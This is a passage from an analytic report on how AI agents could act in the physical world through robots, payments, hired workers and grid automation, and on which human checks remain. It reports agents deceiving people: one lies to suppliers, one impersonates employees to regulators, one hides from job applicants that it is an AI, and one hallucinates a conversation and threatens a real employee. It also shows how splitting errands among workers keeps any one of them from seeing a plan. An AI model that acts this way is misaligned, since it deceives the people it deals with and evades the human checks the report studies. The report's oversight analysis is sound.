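Manufacturing and logistics thus took about 3,900 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing industrial robots at a rate of about 300,000 every six months in 2025. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the founder of Smart Analytics Global as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint may be describing the same robots despite this apparent disagreement, because Counterpoint's categories also add up to about 70% if "commercial" includes shows and guiding visitors.

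Orders are even weaker evidence. The robotics company 1X is taking pre-orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, with a refundable $200 deposit, so a customer can order one without having decided to buy it.

### The people behind the robots

A person can still be involved after a robot such as NEO appears to have taken over. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks that NEO can't yet do by itself. The expert still does part of the work, but may be in another country and see only what the cameras show. The expert could notice something suspicious, as a cleaner might, but would know less about the household than a cleaner and might connect for only a few minutes.

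People also have to prepare the workplace before the robot starts. For its humanoid trial, BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. These changes suggest that places designed for people still need some redesign for humanoids, even though humanoids are supposed to fit into them.

*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies adapt Physical Intelligence's models. A customer usually collects demonstrations, trains the model, tests it on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this work, one early customer, Almond, had a model that smooths the rough edges of parts for its own robots. As with laboratory protocols, people may not have to repeat much of this work for a second robot.

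A robot needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. Somebody has to replace worn parts, clean camera lenses and, unless the robot can dock itself, charge or change its batteries. Like Ginkgo's loading staff, a technician can do this without knowing what the robot's work is for.

### Hands, supply and safety

All the arms in the π0.7 tests had simple two-fingered grippers, which can hold a shirt or an espresso cup but can't do everything a hand can. Figure's newer humanoid has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, which should help with small or hidden objects. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids competing with ordinary factory machines must match them on speed, energy use and maintenance costs.

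Supply limits how quickly humanoids can spread. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Bank of America estimates 90,000, which would require far more shipments in the second half of the year than in the first. Chinese companies made at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, according to IDC and Smart Analytics Global, so a trade dispute could cut off most of the supply to other countries.

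This limit may matter less than it appears, because software can also make older hardware more useful. π0.7 folded shirts using UR5e industrial arms, which many factories already use for other work. An owner would need to add cameras, a suitable gripper and a connection to the model. The arm would still be fixed in one place, but it could be enough for a step such as unpacking parts or loading a machine.

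Safety rules are another obstacle. *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reproduces IFR's advice that robots should meet the safety standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), along with its warning that AI-driven autonomy makes testing much more complex. Inspectors can check every movement of an arm that repeats one program, but not every movement a VLA might produce. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safer, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Interact Analysis lists missing safety standards among the reasons it doesn't expect a broad commercial breakthrough before 2032.

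Certification is a deliberate control to prevent injuries. Like a speed limit in MHS, it doesn't restrict what a robot carries. A company working in an empty building might also worry less about injuries, and could use robots that inspectors wouldn't allow near a production line.

The company that runs a robot's model could restrict what the robot is asked to do. Most of Physical Intelligence's early customers used models that the company hosted on its own computers, so it may be able to keep records and cut off a customer. Relying on a connection has also caused network problems for some of those customers. But the company has published its π0 and π0.5 models, and anyone who runs one of them on a local computer avoids both the network problems and the oversight.

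### Demonstrations and dependable work

Sceptics of general-purpose robots often start from Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but could hardly give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are.

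The paradox explains why programmers failed to write rules for folding a towel. It is a weaker argument against a model that learns from recordings, because people can demonstrate a skill without understanding it. The lower failure rates that Amin and colleagues achieved also suggest that robots can improve with practice beyond what their operators showed them.

A more serious objection is that a demonstration is weak evidence that a robot can work dependably. Developers choose the task, the room and often which attempt to publish. They may not know whether a task is new to the robot. Physical Intelligence presented loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as an example of π0.7 combining skills in a new way, and disclosed that the training data included a few related recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes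 one set of these, in which a different robot opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the demonstrated task. The company replies that the model is meant to recombine familiar actions.

General-purpose robots could help with many of the human steps that slow AI action. These steps often consist of ordinary actions such as opening, carrying and pouring, which are the most likely to appear in training data. The robots would help much less with a plan that needed delicate or unusual handling.

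Independent tests are rare. In Atreya, Pertsch and Lee's *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven general-purpose models on real robots in more than 600 paired trials. The tasks and rooms varied, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test. The project isn't fully independent of the industry, because one of its lead authors, Karl Pertsch, is also an author of the π0.7 paper.

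RoboArena ranks seven models against one another, and even the top-ranked one could fail half the time. Estimating how many people a robot replaces would require knowing how often it needed help over months of ordinary work. BMW could supply one such figure by publishing how often its staff had to step in during those 1,250 hours.

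## Payments made by AI agents

Even if robots take over carrying and loading, someone still has to buy the materials. In Anthropic's shop, the AI agent Claudius had to ask a person before each purchase because it had no way to pay. By late 2026, card networks, AI companies and cryptocurrency firms were all offering ways for agents to pay. Some of these systems still require a person to approve every purchase, while others need a person only to supply the money at the start.

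### What a payment needs

Any payment over the internet needs five things:

- Identity: somebody knows who is paying.
- Authorisation: the owner of the money agrees to the payment.
- A credential: the payer has something that gives access to the money, such as a card number.
- Settlement: the money moves to the seller.
- Liability: a rule determines who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

Settlement has been automated for decades, but online shopping still relied on a person for the other four steps in a payment. The bank checked the customer's identity when opening the account. The customer later supplied the credential by typing in a card number, and authorised the payment by clicking "buy". Visa points out in an article on agent payments that dispute rules were written for a human buyer with judgement who could answer for the purchase.

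An agent could get around much of this by typing in its user's card number, and the shop might not notice. But the agent could then spend up to the card's limit at any shop, and so could anyone who tricked it into revealing the number. The new schemes try to give agents narrower access.

### A purchase by card

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and is at first only for adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* and CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* describe how it works. A purchase goes roughly like this:

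1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which they have to do only once. (Human step.)
2. The agent finds a product and takes it to the shop's checkout.
3. The user sees the shop, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. (Human step.)
4. The wallet keeps a record of what the user approved.
5. The card network issues a token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
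6. The shop charges the token as it would any card. The bank and the network can still refuse the payment.
7. The shop confirms the order. If the goods turn out to be defective, the user can dispute the charge as with an ordinary card purchase.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the agent never has access to the real card details, so a malicious website can't trick it into revealing them. If the user doesn't give the approval in step 3, for example because they are asleep, the network issues no token and the agent can't pay.

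Many websites block automated visitors, which can stop AI agents from buying from online shops. To help shops avoid blocking legitimate agents by accident, OpenAI recommends Web Bot Auth, in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests. The shop's firewall can then recognise the agent and let it in. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works in a similar way and, according to Visa (2025), needs few changes to a shop's checkout page.

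A signature is useful only if the shop trusts whoever vouches for the agent, so these schemes depend on some register of approved agents. Shops will have better control over which agents they admit if they accept signed ones and keep blocking the rest, but less control than before if they stop blocking agents to avoid losing sales.

### One approval for many purchases

In September 2026, Mastercard began letting people give an agent a virtual card and allow it to shop without asking them to approve each purchase, as Sataua reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Cardholders can limit how much the agent spends, restrict it to certain shops, or require approval before checkout. A system called Verifiable Intent records the agent's mandate, meaning who authorised it and what it may buy.

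Visa has a similar scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to Particle News, its Intelligent Commerce Connect component lets users set budgets, a maximum for each purchase, permitted shops and time windows. It began as a pilot, and Visa said in September that it was still deploying Intelligent Commerce.

An office manager might authorise an agent in January to spend up to $60 a month on printer paper at two named shops. The agent can then place orders all year. The human step remains, but it comes before anybody knows what the orders will be. The manager can judge whether the limits are sensible, but won't spot an odd order in August unless somebody reviews the purchases afterwards.

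### A purchase without a card or an account

Cards are a poor way to pay very small amounts because part of the fee is usually fixed. If a shop pays a fixed fee of 30 cents, the fee on a five-cent purchase is six times the price. Agents often need to buy things this small, such as a single search result or a few seconds of computing. Visa calls these purchases micro commerce, and calls consumer-sized purchases made on a person's behalf macro commerce.

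The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a system for small payments, in May 2025. It uses stablecoins, digital coins whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Payments go through a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. x402 is named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s but hardly anybody used.

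BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?* gives the example of an agent buying a newspaper article:

1. The agent requests the article.
2. The publisher's server replies with code 402 and a price, such as 25 cents.
3. The agent pays in the stablecoin USDC, if it has permission and enough money.
4. The agent repeats the request with proof of payment.
5. The server sends the article.

An agent using x402 needs no account, form or subscription. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* lists human approval as another delay that x402 avoids. A person still has to put money in the agent's wallet but doesn't have to be present when the agent spends it.

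Having a person approve each payment makes little sense when the amounts are tiny. The payments company t54 has handled more than 20 million agent payments without human approval, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. Each was for between a tenth of a cent and one cent, so 20 million of them would total at most $200,000. This is the supplier's own claim. Its customers might accept the risk of unapproved payments because the sums are so small.

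### Where a person must approve

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes three other schemes that are in use or under development. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. In the version Google published in 2025, the user can sign for a particular basket or sign a set of conditions in advance. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the company Tempo, is for payments between programs. According to Dune, a data company that accepts MPP payments, an agent can commit to a spending limit and then make a stream of small payments within that limit.

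Mastercard also has a product called Pay for Machines, which builds on x402. In Roberts (2026), *AI agents are shopping like never before*, the owner of a snack-bar business gives her agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. The agent buys the images, music, script and advertising space.

| Scheme | Where a person must approve |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase |
| ACP | In the conversation, when completing the purchase |
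| AP2 | Either the basket or a set of conditions in advance |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | When giving the agent a card; each purchase only if the cardholder wants this |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | When enrolling a card and setting limits |
| Mastercard Pay for Machines | When setting the budget |
| MPP | When funding the agent |
| x402 with stablecoins | When funding the agent's wallet |

Some schemes in the table do different jobs. AP2 is for proving permission and x402 is for requesting payment, so one purchase could use both. x402 can also take card payments. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, described it to Roberts as a messaging language that works with any form of payment both sides accept. An x402 payment by card may therefore keep the bank's checks, which a stablecoin payment may lack.

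OpenAI intends to move down the table, and expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category or time. But its shopping plans have changed before. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon turned to helping people find and compare products instead, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

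### How much agents actually spend

Published totals for x402 differ widely. The most careful count comes from Visa and the data company Artemis, which removed payments they identified as tests or as wash activity, where people move money between their own wallets to make a service look busy. The OECD's incident monitor gives a much higher figure in an AI-generated summary, *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), but that figure may include other systems.

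| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| OECD | To May 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| TRM Labs | To September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| x402scan, a tracking site | To early November 2026 | 236 million | $56.5 million | 24 cents |

Visa's article describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but the totals it reports work out to about 14 cents. A few large payments could pull the average well above the typical amount. But the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis found that even the most common payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, were between one and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

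Monthly figures are harder to trust. CoinDesk's *Visa, Mastercard and Ripple back x402 as agent payments average 32 cents* (2026) reported 75 million payments worth $24 million in the 30 days to mid-July, but the totals in the table rose by only about 23 million payments between May and September. CoinDesk may have been repeating an old number, since Particle News had already given $24 million for "the past 30 days" in its earlier report on Visa's scheme.

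Many of these payments may not come from AI agents. Hodge concludes that most of the volume on x402 isn't agentic and that much of it isn't commerce. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of payments doesn't measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture payments. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, a later analysis by Visa and Artemis put adjusted x402 volume at $19 million and found that about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of it. Those wallets averaged a little over $4,000 each, which looks more like a small group of developers and businesses than a new economy.

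Chainalysis reports some signs of real use. Among wallets that paid on at least two days, the share whose owners added more money within 30 days rose from 70.6% to 89.3% in under a year, according to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. This excludes people who tried x402 once and gave up. The median time between funding a wallet and making its first x402 payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the earlier wallets were probably opened for other purposes before x402 became popular, but the 18-minute median suggests that setting up an agent to spend money is now very quick.

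In late October 2026, Roberts wrote that agents had been on an unprecedented shopping spree. A week later, BTC-ECHO reported only about three million x402 payments in the previous 30 days, compared with an average of about 13 million a month since the launch. Reports of growth often use the cumulative total, which can't fall when activity does. Some payments may have moved to blockchains that x402scan doesn't cover.

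Agents made very few card purchases at first. In December 2025, Visa (2025) announced that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of purchases initiated by agents, and predicted that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and checked out alone. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) still called such payments "the next frontier". That description fit consumer purchases in early 2026, but x402 was already handling many tiny payments without anyone approving each one.

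Juniper Research estimates that agents will handle $8 billion of commerce in 2026 and $1.5 trillion by 2030, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*. If the 2026 figure is roughly right, all x402 payments since 2025 would total less than 1% of it. But the 2026 figure probably includes many purchases that a person approved.

### The final click

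Shoppers seem to want agents to find things more than to pay for them. Sataua reports that in a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set beforehand. More than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them at all. They most valued alerts about price drops and comparisons between shops. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, fits these preferences because it goes through the checkout but leaves the final approval to the user.

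People may be unusually reluctant to let an agent buy their clothes, because many enjoy choosing them. The same shoppers might gladly let an agent reorder washing powder, and a business buying spare parts has even less reason to want to approve each purchase. Frequent shoppers could also stop approving each purchase once the requests become tiresome, as many Claude Code users did with individual actions.

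The survey is also weak evidence about the response window, because anyone who wants an agent to act without supervision can already choose a scheme that allows it, whatever the other 93% prefer.

### Which controls remain

Payment systems have several deliberate controls, and they fare differently when an agent does the buying.

**Knowing the customer.** Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their customers' identities, so an agent using a card spends from an account that belongs to an identified person or company. Cryptocurrency exchanges in many countries have to make similar checks, but any person or program can create a wallet without giving a name. CoinDesk notes that an x402 buyer needs no account or earlier relationship with the seller. Investigators can later trace coins through the public record, which may help them find a culprit but won't stop a payment.

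European rules on strong authentication normally require two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, with exceptions for some small or repeated payments. ChatGPT Wallet's security check does a similar job for every purchase. An agent has no fingerprint, so mandate-based schemes must rely on the check a person passed when setting the mandate's limits. Stablecoin wallets generally need only a secret key, which a program can hold.

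**Spending caps.** Both kinds of scheme can include spending caps. Circle, which issues USDC, lets agents hold and spend it within preset limits. But not every agent has a cap. In February 2026, engineer Nik Pash gave an agent a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency, told it to make no mistakes and set it to trade. Within days, a stranger asked the agent for a small donation and it sent them its entire token holdings, worth a six-figure sum, according to HODL FM. A limit in the wallet's software would still have applied after the agent made its mistake, whereas Pash's instruction was only text for the agent to interpret.

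**Fraud monitoring.** Visa's *Agentic Commerce* describes analysing hundreds of signals across about 300 billion transactions a year to assess risk. Such systems can flag an agent's legitimate purchases as suspicious, so OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies to get them accepted. This removes false alarms, but it also means the software must treat some machine-like buying as normal. A stablecoin payment doesn't pass through a card network or the buyer's bank, though a wallet provider may run its own checks.

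**Reversibility.** A cardholder can often dispute a charge weeks later and get the money back. A stablecoin payment is usually final within seconds unless the recipient returns it, so Pash couldn't cancel the transfer. t54 is trying to add something like card disputes to agent payments, according to its founder's description in CoinTurk's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*.

These controls mostly protect the owner of the money. A bank's software checks whether the cardholder agreed to a purchase, so a harmful order authorised by the cardholder or a valid mandate may look normal. A spending cap may not stop a dangerous purchase either, since the item can cost less than $60. Reversing a payment doesn't bring back a chemical that has already arrived. Limits on an agent's own wallet don't apply to money it steals, and Roberts mentions recent cases of agents hacking into cryptocurrency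 wallets.

For now, the lack of approval matters most for digital services, because agents mostly use stablecoins to pay for data, computing and other software. An agent buying a physical object will usually need a seller who takes cards. Card payments go through banks that know the customer, and a person may have to approve them. Mandates could weaken that protection without any change to the card system if users choose to approve payments less often.

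### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If the office manager's agent buys $60 worth of printer ink instead of paper, the mandate gives the manager good evidence for a dispute, because it shows that the purchase was outside the agent's instructions. If the agent buys the right paper but in a size that doesn't fit the printer, the record shows only that the manager authorised a purchase of paper. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to buy from a fake shop, both the manager and the agent's developer can claim to be victims.

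Visa's article lists four parties who might be responsible for such mistakes: the person who gave the agent the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, and the merchant. It concludes that existing law wasn't written for this kind of delegation and may offer no clear precedent. Dispute rules are also designed for a single identifiable order. If an agent pays other agents, which then pay others thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

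Mastercard told Sataua that purchases made by an agent would have the same protections people value in other card purchases. When she asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent but didn't say who would bear the loss. A mandate can help establish what the user asked for, but it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake.

The decision about who pays for agents' mistakes will affect how long the human steps last. If banks or AI companies have to pay, they will have a reason to keep spending caps low and to ask for approval when an order looks odd. If users bear the loss, the companies will have less reason to slow a sale down, and users will have to set the limits themselves.

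## Buying labour, goods and services through software

An agent that can pay for things doesn't have to wait for general-purpose robots, because many people already sell physical work to customers they never meet. A courier will carry a box across a city for anyone who books online. A contract manufacturer makes parts to its customers' designs, and a decorator may paint a room after a phone call.

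In early 2026, Andon Labs asked an AI agent called Luna to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The painters needed no special technology to work for Luna.

An order for a custom-made part could go roughly like this:

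1. The agent uploads a design to the manufacturer's website.
2. Software or an engineer checks that the factory can make the part, and quotes a price. (Sometimes a human step.)
3. The agent pays.
4. Workers load the machines, finish the part and pack it. (Human steps.)
5. A courier delivers it. (Human step.)

The clearest documented example of an agent ordering made-to-order goods is a modest one from the second phase of Project Vend, in which an agent called Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reports that Clothius's most popular custom product was a stress ball.

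### Hands and checks

A customer in Porto offered €9 for somebody to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human* that somebody did it, although the offer gave no reason. The job was probably harmless, but the worker couldn't have known what the video was for. A worker in this position is a human step in the action chain but provides only physical labour. To act as a check, they would need to see enough of the plan to recognise a problem.

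Suppose a plan consists of ten errands and looks suspicious only to someone who knows about two particular ones. A worker who runs all ten will see both. If two workers run five each, chosen at random, there is a 44% chance that one of them sees both. If ten workers run one each, nobody sees both. The plan has ten human steps in every case, so counting the steps wouldn't show how likely it is that any worker sees both errands.

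A company that received all ten orders could compare them, as a cloud lab can compare its customers' requests. But if the agent found one worker through Yelp, another through a courier's website and a third through a job advertisement, no company would see all ten orders.

### Sign-ups and completed jobs on RentAHuman

The Porto offer appeared on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, an agent or a person posts a task with a location, a budget and the proof required, then chooses a worker. The worker does the task and sends the proof, such as a photo. The site holds the payment in escrow and releases it when the customer approves the proof. Agents can use the site through MCP, the same standard that connects them to other software. At launch, workers were paid in stablecoins, according to The Decoder's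 *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites a later platform figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups. The platform's homepage advertises over 787,000 profiles but does not list the number of completed tasks.

Independent counts suggest that little work was getting done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 public listings on 20 February:

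| Status | Listings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Even the 37 completed listings are doubtful, because 35 of them had no record of anybody filling the job. Customers can close a listing themselves, so "completed" may mean only that they lost interest. The paper gives conflicting totals for applications and hires elsewhere, so the status counts are safer evidence.

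Workers' experiences are consistent with this. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

By 31 May, RentAHuman had more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman, while two rival sites were nearly empty. Of the 981, 531 had already been cancelled. Removing promotional posts and others that didn't ask anybody to do a task left 779, just under half of which required action in the physical world.

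Most of the customers also seem to be people. Of those 779 listings, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 "agent" or "bot". Nobody has verified the labels, and they can be wrong. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through interfaces meant for software, yet the site labelled 300 of the 303 as human. People can use those interfaces too, so the true number of agents is unknown. But the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. In October, somebody in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The customer was an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to test the site.

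RentAHuman is therefore poor evidence that agents already hire many people, but better evidence that they could, since an agent needs only one willing worker for an errand. Posting jobs is also very quick, and one account connected through MCP posted 20 with a median gap of 28 seconds. Finding a suitable person and getting them to the right place will usually take much longer.

### What the platform checks

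On its homepage, RentAHuman tells customers to check whether a worker's profile is verified, but it doesn't describe any similar check on customers there. In 31% of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample, customers asked workers to prove their identity. Workers may therefore have to identify themselves to a customer that could be a person, a company or a program.

Mehta and Deshkumar found that some listings sought help with fraud or other abuse, and that the site lacked even basic screening in February. They wrote seven simple rules, such as a search for suspicious wording, and tried them on the 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, of which the researchers counted only one as a false alarm. Basic screening would therefore take little effort. But the researchers wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so they would probably work less well on new ones. Customers could also reword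 their requests, and a request to walk in circles contains no suspicious wording.

An agent can also refuse orders. Anthropic reports that Claudius turned down staff who asked for sensitive items or for instructions to make harmful substances. Such refusals help against harmful requests from customers, but they offer little protection if the agent itself is the source of the problem.

### How well agents manage suppliers

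Running a shop is a harder test than doing one errand, because the agent has to deal with suppliers, staff and customers for months. Claudius, an AI agent that ran a shop, did badly in its first month. It lost the most on metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it didn't order them. For a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also hallucinated a conversation about restocking with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it.

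Better procedures helped in the second phase. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its quotes higher but more realistic. Claudius was still easy to manipulate. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it, they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the business went bankrupt.

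In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits, including one for handling food, according to the Durango Herald. It was worse at ordering ingredients. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

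The egg supplier had no reason to question the order, since cafés regularly buy eggs. The baristas noticed because they knew the kitchen. So staff who work with an agent every day are more likely to act as a check on it than suppliers who see one order.

Agents can also mislead the people they deal with. The Durango Herald reports that in an earlier simulation, an agent running a vending machine lied to suppliers about competitors' prices and promised customers refunds it never paid.

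### How well agents manage staff

Luna recruited two people for the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, by advertising on the job site Indeed and interviewing applicants. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that its camera was off, it replied that it had no face. Luna then scheduled nobody for opening day but persuaded one of the two recruits to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

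*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months it only issued warnings, until Andon Labs asked it to look up its policies and consider whether the worker was a good fit. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Free Press Journal) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. California's new law on automated dismissals will require a similar review.

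Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that agents often fail to act unless somebody prompts them. This makes them poor managers. It would also hinder a harmful plan that required supervising many people for months, though it would matter much less for a plan that required three errands in one afternoon.

### Profit is a poor test of reach

Neither of Andon Labs' larger businesses has been a commercial success. Luna had a budget of $100,000, and rent was $7,500 a month. Andon Market had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it in April. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop still wasn't profitable in August, and a visitor in September found no customers.

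Accounts of the café differ in tone. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it earned about $4,660 in the first two weeks. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that the café was struggling to make a profit, with sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left of its starting money.

These losses matter less to the friction argument than they would to an investor, because somebody trying to cause harm doesn't need to make a profit. Luna's shop lost money, but Luna still got the walls painted, the shelves stocked and two people hired. Agents can apparently find and instruct suppliers and workers quite well, but they are unreliable at remembering commitments and noticing when a plan makes no sense.

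All of this evidence comes from experiments that Andon Labs helped run, with its staff ready to step in. Without that help, an agent would probably make more mistakes that nobody corrected. Newer models may do better than those tested.

### The firm behind the agent

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't hold a contract, a bank account or a company in its own name. JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or developer that connected it to the site. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease on Luna's shop and helped with permits. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the worker's pay.

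When a firm is responsible for its agent's orders, workers and suppliers know whom to hold to account, and the firm has a reason to supervise the agent. The firm doesn't have to read every order, though. One signature can cover a three-year lease, and one payment mandate can cover a year of purchases.

An agent's lack of legal status is a much bigger obstacle where someone checks documents, as landlords and banks normally do, than it is for a small errand. A program can hold stablecoins without a bank account, so an agent acting without its owner's knowledge might still be able to pay a courier. The parcel would be delivered even if the courier later had trouble working out who was legally responsible.

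An agent may also use a real person's name. PYMNTS reports that the AI running the Stockholm café impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Requiring a human to submit an application protects little if officials accept an email as evidence that a human submitted it. Phoning the employee would be a better check, though slower.

### Two readings

Hiring people can support the friction argument, because every job brings in a person who can ask questions, refuse or report something odd, and the messages and payments leave records. The baristas show that this human check can work when staff know the business and feel free to object. Karakaya, an academic quoted in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), warns that an agent's mistakes can harm people if the organisation around it overlooks them.

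But agents can already complete many action chains by hiring people, including some that robots may not manage for years. The median price on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker. Slow progress in robotics therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally slow progress in what agents can get done.

Ordinary errands fit the second view better because the worker has little reason to ask questions, while long or unusual projects fit the first because they need people who understand more of the plan. Platforms could make errands somewhat safer by verifying customers and showing workers each customer's identity and stated purpose for the job. A dishonest customer could invent a purpose, but would have to give the same worker a believable reason for every further job.

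## Automated control of power grids

An agent that hires a courier needs a person for every delivery. Most actions on a power grid, by contrast, have happened without anyone's approval for decades. Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. When demand runs ahead, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America), and equipment eventually disconnects to protect itself. People can't make corrections that quickly, so engineers have divided the work by timescale:

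| Timescale | Who or what acts | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | Disconnect a damaged line |
| Seconds | Automatic generation control | Raise the output of power stations when frequency falls |
| Every few minutes | Dispatch software | Choose the cheapest mix of power stations that keeps lines within their limits |
| Minutes to hours | Operators in a control room | Switch lines for repairs, deal with emergencies |
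| Years | Planners | Decide where new lines and power stations connect |

Suppose a tree falls on a high-voltage line and cuts off a power station. A relay detects the abnormal current and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. Other power stations then raise their output automatically, first through their own controls and then on signals from a central program. After a large disturbance, correction by the central program or the operators often takes tens of minutes, according to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). The dispatch software calculates a new schedule, the operators send a repair crew, and the planners may later consider whether the area needs a second line.

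The fast layers consist of narrow systems. A relay compares a measurement with a setting that an engineer chose, and engineers can test beforehand what it will do. No person acts at these layers, with or without AI, so the friction argument can't be based on human delay there. Recently, operators have begun trying out learning systems and AI agents for some of the slower decisions.

### Software that advises

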